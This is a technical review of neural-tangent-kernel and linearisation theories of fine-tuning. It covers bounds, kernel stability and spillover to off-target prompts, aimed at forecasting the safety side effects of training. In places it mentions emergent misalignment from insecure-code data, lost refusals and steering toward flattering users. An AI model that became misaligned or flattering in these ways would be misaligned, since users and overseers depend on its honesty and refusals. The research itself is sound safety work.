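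Malladi and colleagues also attribute most of the failures to the prompts. For sorting questions, the prompt was just a colon, which gives the model almost no information about the task. In MNLI and SNLI, the word "Maybe" between two sentences made the text ungrammatical. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results, and the entailment tasks do not fit them neatly. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel failed, but was near chance on RTE, another entailment task, where the kernel succeeded. Starting close to the targets evidently does not fully explain when the kernel succeeds.

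Chat models should get some of the benefit of a good prompt, since their fine-tuning data usually come in a format they already know. But 64 examples per label is very little data. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments the linearised model's error grew with dataset size.

### A proof without the nearly solved task

Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning stays linear, but they had to assume that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) drops this assumption. It studies networks with attention layers, which let each token use information from the others, and shows that the linearisation error and the change in the kernel both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the network's width.

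The proof starts from the random weights at which pretraining began. Near this starting point, the Jacobian changes slowly. The pretrained weights lie within a distance of order 1/√d of this starting point, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a similar distance, so they stay in a region where the Jacobian is nearly constant.

The weak step is the claim about pretraining, which holds only if pretraining was itself lazy. That is hard to reconcile with the internal features that real language models learn. The proof also assumes squared loss, a learning rate that falls as 1/d, where d is the model's width, and attention scores divided by d instead of the usual √d. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, 1/√d is about 0.009, but this is not an estimate of the error because an unknown constant multiplies it. The theorem shows that linear fine-tuning of a transformer is mathematically possible, but not whether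 any model in use meets its conditions.

### Forcing a run to stay linear

A developer who wants a predictable fine-tuning run can encourage linearity by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖Δθ‖² on weight changes. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues study how close to linear this penalty keeps the model.

Their theorems use three numbers. E is the model's total error on the training data at the start, L is the fastest rate at which its outputs can change as the weights move, and M is the fastest rate at which its Jacobian can change. The first result limits how far the weights can travel by time t:

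distance ≤ 2LE (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without the penalty this limit becomes 2LEt, which grows for as long as training continues. With the penalty it never exceeds 2LE/λ. The second result limits the gap between the real and linearised outputs on the training inputs:

gap ≤ 2L²E (4ME/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

L and M are valid only within some radius r of the starting weights, so a third result gives the penalty needed to keep the weights within that radius, λ = 2LE/r. With a weaker penalty, the guarantee holds only up to a certain time. To make the argument work, the researchers switch off the penalty whenever it would increase the training error.

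The bound on the gap is weak because it keeps growing with t, while the gap itself cannot exceed 2E. This limit holds because neither model's training error ever rises above its starting value. If L, E and λ all equal 1 and M is 0.1, the bound passes 2E at about t = 1.5 and is uninformative from then on. The bound also does not cover the error on off-target prompts, which can be larger.

The formula has a "+1" because the proof compares a real model trained with the penalty to a linearised model trained without it. Even if the real model were exactly linear (M = 0), the two would still differ after training, and the bound would be positive. A forecaster can avoid this mismatch by giving the linearised model the same penalty.

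The paper also doesn't provide values for L and M in the formula. It estimates how sharply RoBERTa's outputs differ between pairs of inputs, whereas L and M describe what happens when the weights change.

The experiments are more informative. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base with eight values of λ on CoLA and SST-2, using cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. These are some of their results:

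| Task | λ | Distance moved | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 0.210 | 79.7 |
| CoLA | 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 0.179 | 80.2 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 0.138 | 79.6 |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 0.106 | 74.6 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.40 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.520 | 3.22 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
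| SST-2 | 10 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

On CoLA, a penalty of 10 cut the divergence by about a third with almost no loss of accuracy, while a penalty of 50 halved it but lowered accuracy by five points. The pattern was less regular on SST-2, where a penalty of 0.1 shortened the distance the weights moved by more than a third but increased the divergence. The divergence fell below its unpenalised size only once the penalty reached 5. A weak penalty can evidently leave the weights in a more curved region than no penalty would.

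Even the penalised models were some way from linear. A divergence of 0.54 is the gap between a model that is certain of a label and one that gives it a probability of 58%. With the strongest penalty on SST-2, the second probability would still be only 73%. A fine-tuned model and its linear approximation would often give noticeably different probabilities for the same review, although the paper's title says that linearisation explains fine-tuning.

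Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say their analysis applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. A companion abstract, *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization* (2025), states that fine-tuning is "not always well captured by a linearized approximation". A company that sells fine-tuning of its own model could impose the penalty on customers' runs to make their side effects easier to forecast, but it could not impose it on anyone who has a copy of the weights.

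### What the kernel's spectrum predicts

If a run is close to linear, the kernel at the starting weights should also indicate how well training will go. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested this with the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest after adding a small constant to both. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the training examples reinforce one another along one of the kernel's principal components.

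With LoRA applied to one type of weight matrix in three layers, the condition number was 2,320 for CoLA, 451 for SST-2, 39 for Yelp reviews and 10 for IMDb film reviews. Accuracy after training rose in the same order, from 73% on CoLA to 89% on IMDb. The calculation used only 32 training examples per task. For Yelp it took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

The pattern comes from only four tasks, and it did not hold when the researchers varied the trained matrices within a single task. On Yelp, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The researchers attribute this to the added constant, which they kept fixed although it should vary with the number and type of trainable weights. Their theory does not clearly predict the pattern across tasks either. It uses the smallest eigenvalue to set an upper bound on the training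 error, but that eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. The bound is then roughly the error of a model that outputs zero for every input.

The spectrum of the kernel among training examples may distinguish hard tasks from easy ones with little compute. But a forecast for an off-target prompt depends on the kernel between that prompt and the training data, which the spectrum doesn't describe.

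### A kernel that keeps its direction and changes its size

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and mental-health tasks, and compared the kernel after each of ten passes through the data with the kernel at the start. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 in nearly every case. In another experiment, with four models on the financial task, full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, gave values from 0.985 to 0.999. The lowest value, 0.959, came after the first pass of a LoRA run, and the cosine rose back above 0.999 one pass later. The kernel did not drift away when Llama was trained for 50 passes.

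The kernel's overall size did change. Wang and colleagues prove that if the kernel keeps its direction exactly and only grows or shrinks, the model passes through the same outputs as it would with a fixed kernel, only faster or slower. In the formula for training to a perfect fit, doubling every kernel value doubles K(x,X) and halves K(X,X)⁻¹, so the prediction stays the same. A run that stops early is harder to forecast, because one would have to know how much faster or slower the model was learning, which requires measuring the kernel during the run.

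A cosine slightly below 1 adds an error that the theorem bounds. At 0.99, the bound is about 14% of the kernel's overall size times the size of the training error. At 0.999 it is 4.5%, and at 0.959 it is 30%. These errors apply at every moment of training and can accumulate.

The change in a kernel as a percentage of its overall size is a poor guide to whether forecasts for off-target prompts will hold. Suppose a kernel covers one training prompt and one off-target prompt. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself, and the value between them is 0.05. If fine-tuning changes that 0.05 to −0.05, the forecast for the off-target prompt changes from a small rise to a small fall, yet the cosine between the two kernels is still 0.995. Forecasts of spillover depend on the kernel's small entries, which have little effect on the cosine because the large entries dominate it.

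Even a cosine of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee a small linearisation error. If every slope doubles steadily during an update, all kernel values quadruple and the cosine stays at 1. The average slope is then 1.5 times the starting slope, so multiplying the starting Jacobian by Δθ gives only two thirds of the true change. The MNLI runs show that, in practice, a kernel can pass a stability test while the linearised model fails.

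The choice of outputs and prompts further limits the result. The kernel adds up contributions from every logit in the vocabulary, whereas a forecast about refusals concerns only the few logits that determine whether the model refuses. In the experiment with four models, all 100 prompts came from the financial task. The high cosines therefore support using the kernel at the starting weights to compare prompts that resemble the training data, but not to predict the size of an effect on a request for help with robbing a bank.

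Wang and colleagues used the kernel to select training data, which this evidence roughly supports because selection only requires the kernel to rank examples well on average. They started with 1,000 examples from one specialised field, added the 9,000 general examples with the highest average kernel value to those 1,000, and trained on the mixture. Llama's average score over eight tasks was 76.6, compared with 74.3 when the general examples were picked at random and 68.7 with the specialised data alone.

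The paper also compared kernel regression with fine-tuning. The kernel scored 71.6% on the financial task, against 77.3% for the fine-tuned model, 54.5% against 52.4% on the legal task, and 88.4% against 85.1% on the mental-health task. The paper treats these similar scores as further evidence that a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning well. But the kernel scored higher than the fine-tuned model on two of the three tasks, so it is not reproducing that model's answers.

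### Adding and scaling weight changes

Anyone with the starting and fine-tuned weights can also test linearity without computing gradients, by running the model at other combinations of the two on any prompt. In a linearised model, adding two weight changes adds their effects on every output, and doubling a change doubles its effect.

Adding two updates tests for a different kind of nonlinearity than scaling or reversing one. In the earlier two-weight model, changing the weights by a and b raises the test output by 0.6a + 0.8b − 0.2a². Raising the first weight by 1 raises the output by 0.4, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 0.8. Raising both raises it by 1.2, which is exactly the sum. But doubling the first change still raises the output by 0.4 instead of 0.8, and reversing it lowers the output by 0.8 instead of 0.4. For two updates u and v, adding them detects only the curvature that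 links them, uᵀHv, while scaling or reversing u detects the curvature along u, uᵀHu.

This suggests a check that takes little compute, which is to move the weights only halfway to their fine-tuned values, double the resulting change in output and compare it with the change from the full update. To second order, the difference between the two is half the linearisation error. In the example, half of the first update raises the output by 0.25. Doubling that gives 0.5, which is 0.1 above the true change of 0.4, while the linear forecast of 0.6 is 0.2 above it.

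Weight arithmetic became popular as a way to edit models. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023) subtracts the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a "task vector", then adds several vectors to combine skills or subtracts one to remove a skill. These edits work often enough to look like evidence that fine-tuning is linear.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this explanation on models that match images with text and found it wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning was not linear enough to account for the results, and linearised models with the same weight changes classified images less accurately. The results depended on a property they call weight disentanglement, where each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. Models trained in linearised form from the start had more of this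 property, and their task vectors combined better. Sun and Raskutti later derived the same condition from their own linearisation result.

A network is disentangled if adding one task's vector does not change its outputs on inputs from other tasks. Nonlinear networks can have this property, so successful task arithmetic does not prove linearity. Linearity does not guarantee disentanglement either, because adding task B's vector τ to a linear network leaves its output on an input x from task A unchanged only if J(x)τ = 0, which need not hold. A safety forecast has to establish that there is no such spillover between tasks.

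In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a trait, such as telling users what they want to hear, and a second copy to show its opposite. The difference between the two weight changes gave a direction that they added to a model or subtracted from it. If the model is close to linear, taking this difference cancels whatever both runs had in common, such as a shift towards the format of the training data. The edits carried over to prompts unlike the training data, often further than edits to the model's internal activations did. They could also partly restore refusals lost in later fine-tuning. But pushing far enough along the direction damaged the model's general abilities, so the effects did not simply keep scaling. As with task vectors, these results show that the sign of an effect often carries over to new prompts,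 but are weaker evidence about its size.

In a linear model, the effects of weight changes add. However, training on two datasets together need not give the sum of the weight changes from training on each separately. Suppose one dataset requires an output with Jacobian (1, 0) to rise by 1, and a second requires the same of an output with Jacobian (0.6, 0.8). Training on each separately gives weight changes of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their sum raises both outputs by 1.6. Training on both together gives (1, 0.5), which raises each output by exactly 1. The sum has a larger effect because the datasets overlap, so training on either one also raises the other's output by 0.6.

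Two updates can also change behaviour by more than the sum of their separate effects. If an answer has a probability of 1% and each update adds 2 to its logit relative to the alternatives, either update alone raises the probability to about 7%, and both together raise it to 36%. Bad data spread over several domains has had more than additive effects on how models behave, and this could happen even in a model whose logits respond linearly. A test of linearity should therefore add up changes in logits or log-probability margins, not rates of misbehaviour.

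## From the training inputs to other inputs

A linear forecast has to be accurate on off-target prompts, and agreement on the training inputs is weak evidence that it is. If the real model and a linearised model trained on the same data both fit the targets perfectly, they must agree on the training inputs. The next gradient step corrects any error that curvature causes on a training input, but nothing corrects the errors on off-target prompts.

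The slopes can also change faster on some inputs than on others. In the earlier two-weight model, the training output was exactly linear in the weights and only the test output was curved, so measuring the kernel among the training inputs would have shown no change. The bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues likewise covers only the training inputs.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, report that first-order approximations of trained models had an average relative error of 0.4% to 2.4% across four kinds of task, with language models of up to 34 billion weights. But they wanted to estimate how much each training task contributes to performance on a chosen target task, not to test the approximations on prompts where the model was not meant to change.

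### Tangent-space overlap

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning must change a model's outputs on off-target inputs. Their fine-tuning tangent space is the span of the rows of J(X), the training examples' Jacobians at the starting weights. In the linearised model, gradient descent can change the weights only along directions in this space.

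To describe how sensitive the off-target outputs are to each weight direction, they define the population tangent kernel:

K_eval = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the evaluation inputs x

K_eval has one row and one column per weight, unlike the ordinary tangent kernel, which has one of each per input. If the weights move by a vector v, the mean squared change in the linearised model's outputs on the evaluation inputs is vᵀK_eval v.

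The tangent-space overlap γ is the smallest effect that a step of length 1 within the fine-tuning tangent space can have on these outputs:

γ² = the smallest value of vᵀK_eval v over all v of length 1 in the tangent space

If γ is above zero, every direction in which training can move the weights also changes off-target outputs.

Suppose the only training example has the Jacobian (1, 0), and the two evaluation prompts have Jacobians (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The tangent space is then the first axis. A step of length 1 along it changes the evaluation outputs by 0.6 and 0, so γ² is the average of 0.36 and 0, which is 0.18.

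### The lower bound on spillover

The theorem concerns gradient descent on the squared loss, run until the model fits every training example. It measures spillover as half the mean squared change in output over the evaluation inputs. Let E be the length of the vector of starting errors, Y − f0(X), and let σ_min and σ_max be the smallest and largest singular values of J(X), whose squares are the extreme eigenvalues of K(X,X). With the outputs at their ordinary scale, the result is

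spillover ≥ c (γE/σ_max)²

where c is a fixed constant. E/σ_max is roughly the least distance that the weights must move to remove the training errors, and γ converts this distance into a least effect on the evaluation inputs.

The proof needs the Jacobian to change slowly on both sets of inputs, so it has two smoothness constants. When the weights move a distance s, the stacked training Jacobian changes by at most β_train s, and the Jacobian on the evaluation inputs changes by at most β_eval s in root mean square. Both limits need to hold only within some radius ρ of the starting weights. Λ² denotes the largest eigenvalue of K_eval. The learning rate must be small, and E must be at most a small constant times each of these quantities:

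| Limit on E | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| ρσ_min²/σ_max | The weights stay within the radius ρ |
| σ_min³/(β_train σ_max) | The training errors shrink steadily to zero |
| γσ_min⁴/(Λβ_train σ_max²) | The update stays close to the starting tangent space |
| γσ_min⁴/(β_eval σ_max³) | The linearisation error on evaluation inputs is small compared with the predicted change |

These conditions are strict when the kernel is uneven. With everything else fixed, the last two limits shrink with the square of the kernel's condition number, σ_max²/σ_min². The condition numbers given earlier were 10 for IMDb and 2,320 for CoLA, so the permitted error would be 100 times smaller for IMDb and about 5 million times smaller for CoLA than with a perfectly even kernel. Near-duplicate training examples push σ_min towards zero, and the theorem then covers almost no edits.

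### The proof in four steps

1. The weights must move. Near the start, a step of length 1 changes the stacked training outputs by at most 2σ_max, so fitting the data takes a distance of at least E/(2σ_max). An existing result on lazy training also limits the distance to a constant times σ_max E/σ_min².
2. The movement stays mostly inside the starting tangent space. Each gradient step is a combination of the rows of the current Jacobian, which has changed little. The part of the update outside the space is at most a constant times β_train σ_max E²/σ_min⁴, which for a small enough edit is much less than the total distance.
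3. The part of the update inside the tangent space changes the linearised outputs on the evaluation inputs by at least γ times its length, in root mean square. The part outside could cancel some of this change, but not most of it.
4. The real model stays close to the linearised one on the evaluation inputs, so the change survives in the real outputs.

The last step rests on a bound for the linearisation error that applies outside the training data:

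mean squared linearisation error ≤ β_eval² ‖Δθ‖⁴/3

If β_eval is 1 and the weights move a distance of 0.1, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.006.

This guarantee satisfies the second premise of a linear forecast, but only on average. If all the error fell on one prompt in 10,000, the error on that prompt could be 100 times the root mean square, or nearly 0.6. A developer worried about a few dangerous requests would need β_eval to describe those requests, because an average over ordinary prompts could hide errors on them.

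### Linear regression

For linear regression, f(x) = θ·x, the Jacobian at x is simply x. It never changes, so both smoothness constants are zero. Suppose that the training and evaluation inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrices Σ_train and Σ_eval. K_eval then equals Σ_eval, and with high probability

γ² ≥ ⅓ Tr(Σ_train Σ_eval)/Tr(Σ_train)

spillover ≥ C E² Tr(Σ_train Σ_eval)/Tr(Σ_train)²

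where C is a constant and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Tr(Σ_train Σ_eval) is large if the two sets of inputs vary in the same directions, and zero if they vary only in perpendicular ones. The result requires far fewer training examples than the effective number of directions in which the inputs vary, Tr(Σ_train)²/Tr(Σ_train²), and a similar condition on the two covariance matrices combined.

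Suppose a model has 400 weights, and every coordinate of every input has a variance of 1/400. The inputs then have a length of about 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Changing one training output by 1 changes the output on a fresh input by only about 0.05. These small effects add up, even though no training input resembles the fresh one. Changing 32 training outputs by 1 each gives a mean squared change of about 32/400, or 0.08, so the output on a fresh input typically changes by about 0.28.

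### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, with 80 random numbers per token. They used a linear model, a two-layer network and a model with one attention layer followed by a small network. They first trained each model on 5,000 labelled examples drawn from two populations, A and B. They then shifted the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned on them for 50 steps and measured how much the outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B. They averaged the results for each condition over 40 trials.

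In one set of experiments, the tokens of each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and A and B shared from zero to six of these directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, going from no shared directions to all six raised the mean squared change on B from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. Spillover also tracked the overlap γ computed from the models' Jacobians.

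When all six directions are shared, A and B are the same population, which makes the results less surprising. The formula for the label shift gives a mean square of about 0.16, so the outputs on B changed by about as much as the labels had. This is ordinary learning, where a model applies what it was taught to new inputs from the same source. The conditions with partial overlap are better evidence of spillover.

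The experiments also go beyond what the theorem covers. They used Adam, whose steps need not lie in the fine-tuning tangent space. In the linear model, each input has five tokens with six directions each, so the inputs vary appreciably in only about 30 directions, fewer than the 32 training examples. Spillover still followed overlap, which suggests that the relationship holds more generally than the proof shows.

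Awasthi and colleagues also tested whether inputs far from the fine-tuning data are safer. They gave A and B the same mean but gave B a larger variance, up to at least 64 times that of A. Spillover on B grew as its inputs moved further from A, so distance does not guarantee safety. But these inputs were further away because they were longer vectors, and doubling the length of an input vector doubles any change in a linear model's output. The result may not carry over to prompts that differ in kind, such as a mathematics problem and a request for help with robbing a bank. Distance measured in the starting model's internal activations may be more useful, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that it predicts where emergent misalignment appears.

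Penalising weight movement did not remove the spillover either. With 100 fine-tuning examples, the penalty made the attention model's weights move much less, but spillover remained large where overlap was large. In the linearised model, gradient descent already finds the shortest weight change that fits the data, so a penalty can shorten it further only by leaving part of the edit unlearned. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* found that weight changes of similar length can have very different effects on a model's broader abilities. It also found that many methods meant to stabilise training mainly changed how fast the model degraded along the same path.

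None of Awasthi and colleagues' experiments used a real language model, and they say that confirming their explanation of emergent misalignment requires a more detailed study. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. This evidence is indirect because it concerns activation changes measured after training, whereas γ concerns gradients at the starting weights.

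### More data weakens the guarantee

Adding a training example can enlarge the fine-tuning tangent space but never shrink it. Since γ is a minimum over that space, it can only fall or stay the same. In the example with two evaluation prompts, suppose the developer adds a training example that the model already fits and whose Jacobian is (0, 1). The weight update and the spillover do not change, but γ² falls from 0.18 to 0.10.

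The value of γ also depends on the number of evaluation prompts. A developer who estimates K_eval from 100 requests, with one log-probability margin each, can detect effects along at most 100 weight directions. If the training examples span more than 100 directions, some direction in the tangent space has no effect on those margins, so γ is exactly zero. For the 6,000 insecure-code examples, a useful estimate of γ could require at least 6,000 evaluation prompts.

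Real data may also overlap strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (2022) computed the Jacobians of 5,000 training images and 5,000 images from outside the training distribution, using CIFAR-10 data. The 200 or so most important directions of the two sets aligned well, while less important ones were increasingly close to perpendicular. A minimum over thousands of directions would be close to zero here and would not reflect the overlap in the directions that matter most, so a low γ does not show that fine-tuning is safe.

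### Which prompts change, and in which direction

Even a high γ doesn't indicate the direction of the change. If every slope in J(x) changes sign, the predicted change in output reverses, but the J(x)ᵀJ(x) in K_eval stays the same. The bound also depends on the size of the training errors but not on their sign. If the outputs are margins between refusing and complying, the theorem gives the same bound for an update that strengthens refusals as for one that weakens them.

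An average also does not show which prompts are affected. A mean squared change of 0.04 could come from every margin moving by 0.2, which might alter few answers, or from the margin moving by 2 on one prompt in 100 and not at all on the rest.

A developer who wants reassurance needs an upper bound instead. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, had already derived one for a fixed kernel. They define forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the outputs on an earlier task's inputs. After training on one later dataset,

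forgetting ≤ σ₁² cos²φ ‖Δθ‖²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the earlier task's Jacobian and φ is the smallest angle between the tangent spaces of the two datasets. Perpendicular tangent spaces give no forgetting, and neither does a new dataset that the model already fits, since the weights then stay where they are. In the example with one training example and two evaluation prompts, the bound is 1.8, while the actual sum is 0.36. The bound is loose because it assumes that the whole update goes in the direction to which the earlier outputs are most sensitive.

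Doan and colleagues also give an exact formula for forgetting, which shows that training on one dataset can undo drift caused by another. All their results assume that the kernel stays fixed throughout the sequence of tasks. Awasthi and colleagues argue that this assumption is more realistic for a short fine-tuning run on a few examples.

The Jacobians needed to compute either bound could instead be used to forecast each output separately, including its sign. The theorem is more useful for explaining why spillover is hard to avoid. When γ is above zero, every direction in the fine-tuning tangent space causes some spillover, so preventing it requires an update outside that space rather than smaller steps within it. Orthogonal gradient descent, which Doan and colleagues analyse, does this by storing Jacobians from earlier examples and removing the part of each update that lies along them. In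 the linearised model, this keeps outputs fixed only for the stored examples.

### Feature distortion

Earlier research on image classifiers had identified a different way for fine-tuning to fail outside its training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the final layer (the head) and freezes the features computed by the earlier layers. They were concerned with the reverse of spillover, since they wanted what the model learned to carry over to unfamiliar inputs, as a developer does with safety training.

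Their theory uses a model with two linear layers. For example, let the output be v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1 and the new head v starts at 0. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but the only training input is (1, 0), with the target 2. Linear probing raises v to 2, which gives the right answer for every input. Fine-tuning with very small steps raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. It never changes b₂, because the training input has x₂ = 0. The output for the input (0, 1) is therefore about 1.25 instead of 2.

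Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data but not those of inputs perpendicular to it, and the head then adapts to the changed features. They proved that when the pretrained features are good and the starting head is far from correct, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early does not help. In the example, the output for (0, 1) rises from 0 to 1.25 and gets no closer to 2 than that.

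A forecast with a fixed kernel misses this effect. At the start v is 0, so changing b₁ or b₂ alone has no effect on the output. The linearised model therefore puts the whole change into v and predicts an output of 2 for the input (0, 1), the same result as linear probing. The error comes from curvature on the training input, not on the off-target one. Multiplying the starting slopes by the weight change measured after fine-tuning gives exactly the right prediction for (0, 1), but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for the training input. A check on off-target prompts that uses the measured weight change can therefore succeed when a forecast made before training would fail, because the forecast gets the weight change wrong.

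In experiments by Kumar and colleagues on ten datasets of unfamiliar images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probing 66.2%, although fine-tuning did better on images like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%). Linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to replicate the original datasets closely. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

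The feature measurements support the theory less strongly. On a dataset of animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but in the two-layer theory the features of inputs perpendicular to the training inputs would not move at all.

Training the head first and then the whole model largely avoids the problem. In the example, linear probing sets v to 2, so fine-tuning has no error left to correct. On the image datasets, this procedure reached 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than either method alone.

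### Training the final layer first, in the tangent kernel

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, explain the benefit of this procedure by splitting the tangent kernel into two parts:

K(x, x′) = P(x, x′) + F(x, x′)

P is the contribution of the head's weights. It depends on how similar the pretrained features of x and x′ are, and it is the whole kernel during linear probing. F is the contribution of all the weights below the head; training these weights changes the features. F contains the head's weight matrix twice, so doubling the head's weights quadruples F. If the head starts at zero, F is zero and the fixed-kernel forecast for fine-tuning is the same as for linear probing, as in the example.

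Their analysis predicts that fine-tuning will change features less after linear probing, for two reasons. The model's errors are smaller, so there is less left to learn. The head's weights are also larger, because cross-entropy training keeps increasing them. If the weights are twice as large, half the change in features has the same effect on the logits.

Tomihari and Sato tested this with RoBERTa-base. On the RTE entailment task, linear probing raised the size of the head's weights from 0.8 to 31. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features by 21.6, while fine-tuning that started from the trained head moved them by 4.7. On CB, another entailment task, the distances were 22.1 and 12.0. When the researchers rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes, including on film reviews from outside the training distribution.

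The kernel was much worse at predicting which part of the model would change. For ordinary fine-tuning on CB, the feature part F was only about 20% as large as the total predicted change in logits, so most of the change should have come from the head. But in real fine-tuning, the head's weight vectors barely changed, while the features changed a great deal. With LoRA, the predicted contribution of F was 0.04%, yet the features moved 19.2, nearly as far as in full fine-tuning.

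One likely reason is the optimiser. The calculation assumes a single pass of gradient descent, whereas the real runs used Adam for ten passes. Adam moves every weight by a similar amount early in training, and far more weights lie below the head than in it. The other likely reason is that the kernel changed as the features did. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) found that on tasks where a network did worse than its linear approximation, it overfitted mostly because its kernel had changed during training. Linear approximations could still rank some tasks by how hard they were for a real network to learn.

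## Predicting how one training example moves other prompts

The third premise of a linear forecast is that gradients at the starting weights can be used to predict which other prompts' outputs will change, and in which direction. The easiest case is a single gradient step on one example, because the kernel hardly changes in one step. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) worked out how such a step changes the log-probability of every possible next token on another prompt, and used the result to explain several odd effects of fine-tuning.

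### A product of three factors

Call the training example u and the other prompt o, and let p(u) and p(o) be the model's next-token probabilities on each. As before, cross-entropy training pushes the logits at u in the direction y − p(u), the target minus the current probabilities. This is the training signal. The tangent kernel carries the push over to the other prompt, so a step with learning rate η changes the logits at o by

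Δz = η K(o, u) (y − p(u))

K(o, u) is a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary, because every token has its own logit.

The remaining factor comes from the softmax. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. When the logits change slightly, that logarithm changes by the average of Δz, weighted by the probabilities p(o). Each log-probability therefore changes by the token's own Δz minus this average. As a matrix, the softmax term is A(o) = I − 1p(o)ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, and the full decomposition is

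Δ log p(o) ≈ η A(o) K(o, u) (y − p(u))

with an error proportional to η².

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at u, and the first is the target. The training signal is then (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). Let the kernel be 0.5 between each token and itself and 0 between different tokens, and let η be 0.1. The logits at o change by 0.04, −0.025 and −0.015. If the probabilities at o are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the probability-weighted average of these changes is −0.0155. Subtracting it from each logit change gives log-probability changes of 0.0555, −0.0095 and 0.0005. The third token's probability rises slightly even though its logit falls, because the logit falls by less than the average.

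For longer answers, the contributions of all the training answer's tokens add up, and the input for each token includes the text before it. The kernel then compares prompt-answer pairs, so the formula also covers how training on one answer changes the probability of a different answer to the same prompt.

### Extending the formula beyond one step

To reason about the hundreds or thousands of steps in a fine-tuning run, Ren and Sutherland assume that a training example's relative influence on different prompts stays roughly stable. This is weaker than assuming the lazy regime, since the kernel may grow or shrink as long as the prompts that an example affects most remain the same.

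They checked the assumption directly on a small network that learned to read handwritten digits, computing the kernel for 200 images over 1,000 passes through the data. The kernel's size changed a lot, but after the early passes the ranking of digits by how strongly they influenced one another was fairly stable. Computing the kernel of a language model would have taken too much computation, so they divided the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the other two factors, which gives a lower bound on the kernel's strength. This bound was also fairly steady. The second check is weaker because it derives the bound from the same output changes that the theory is supposed to explain, and because a kernel can grow a great deal without its lower bound moving.

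The language-model experiments used 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. During supervised fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts. The trained answers became steadily more likely. Paraphrases became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while scrambled words became less likely from the start. This happens because the kernel raises the probability of answers similar to the trained one, but that effect fades as the training signal shrinks, and the probabilities of all answers must sum to 1.

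During fine-tuning, a good answer to one training question also became more likely as an answer to other training questions, where it was irrelevant. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes hallucinate by reusing phrases or facts from unrelated examples.

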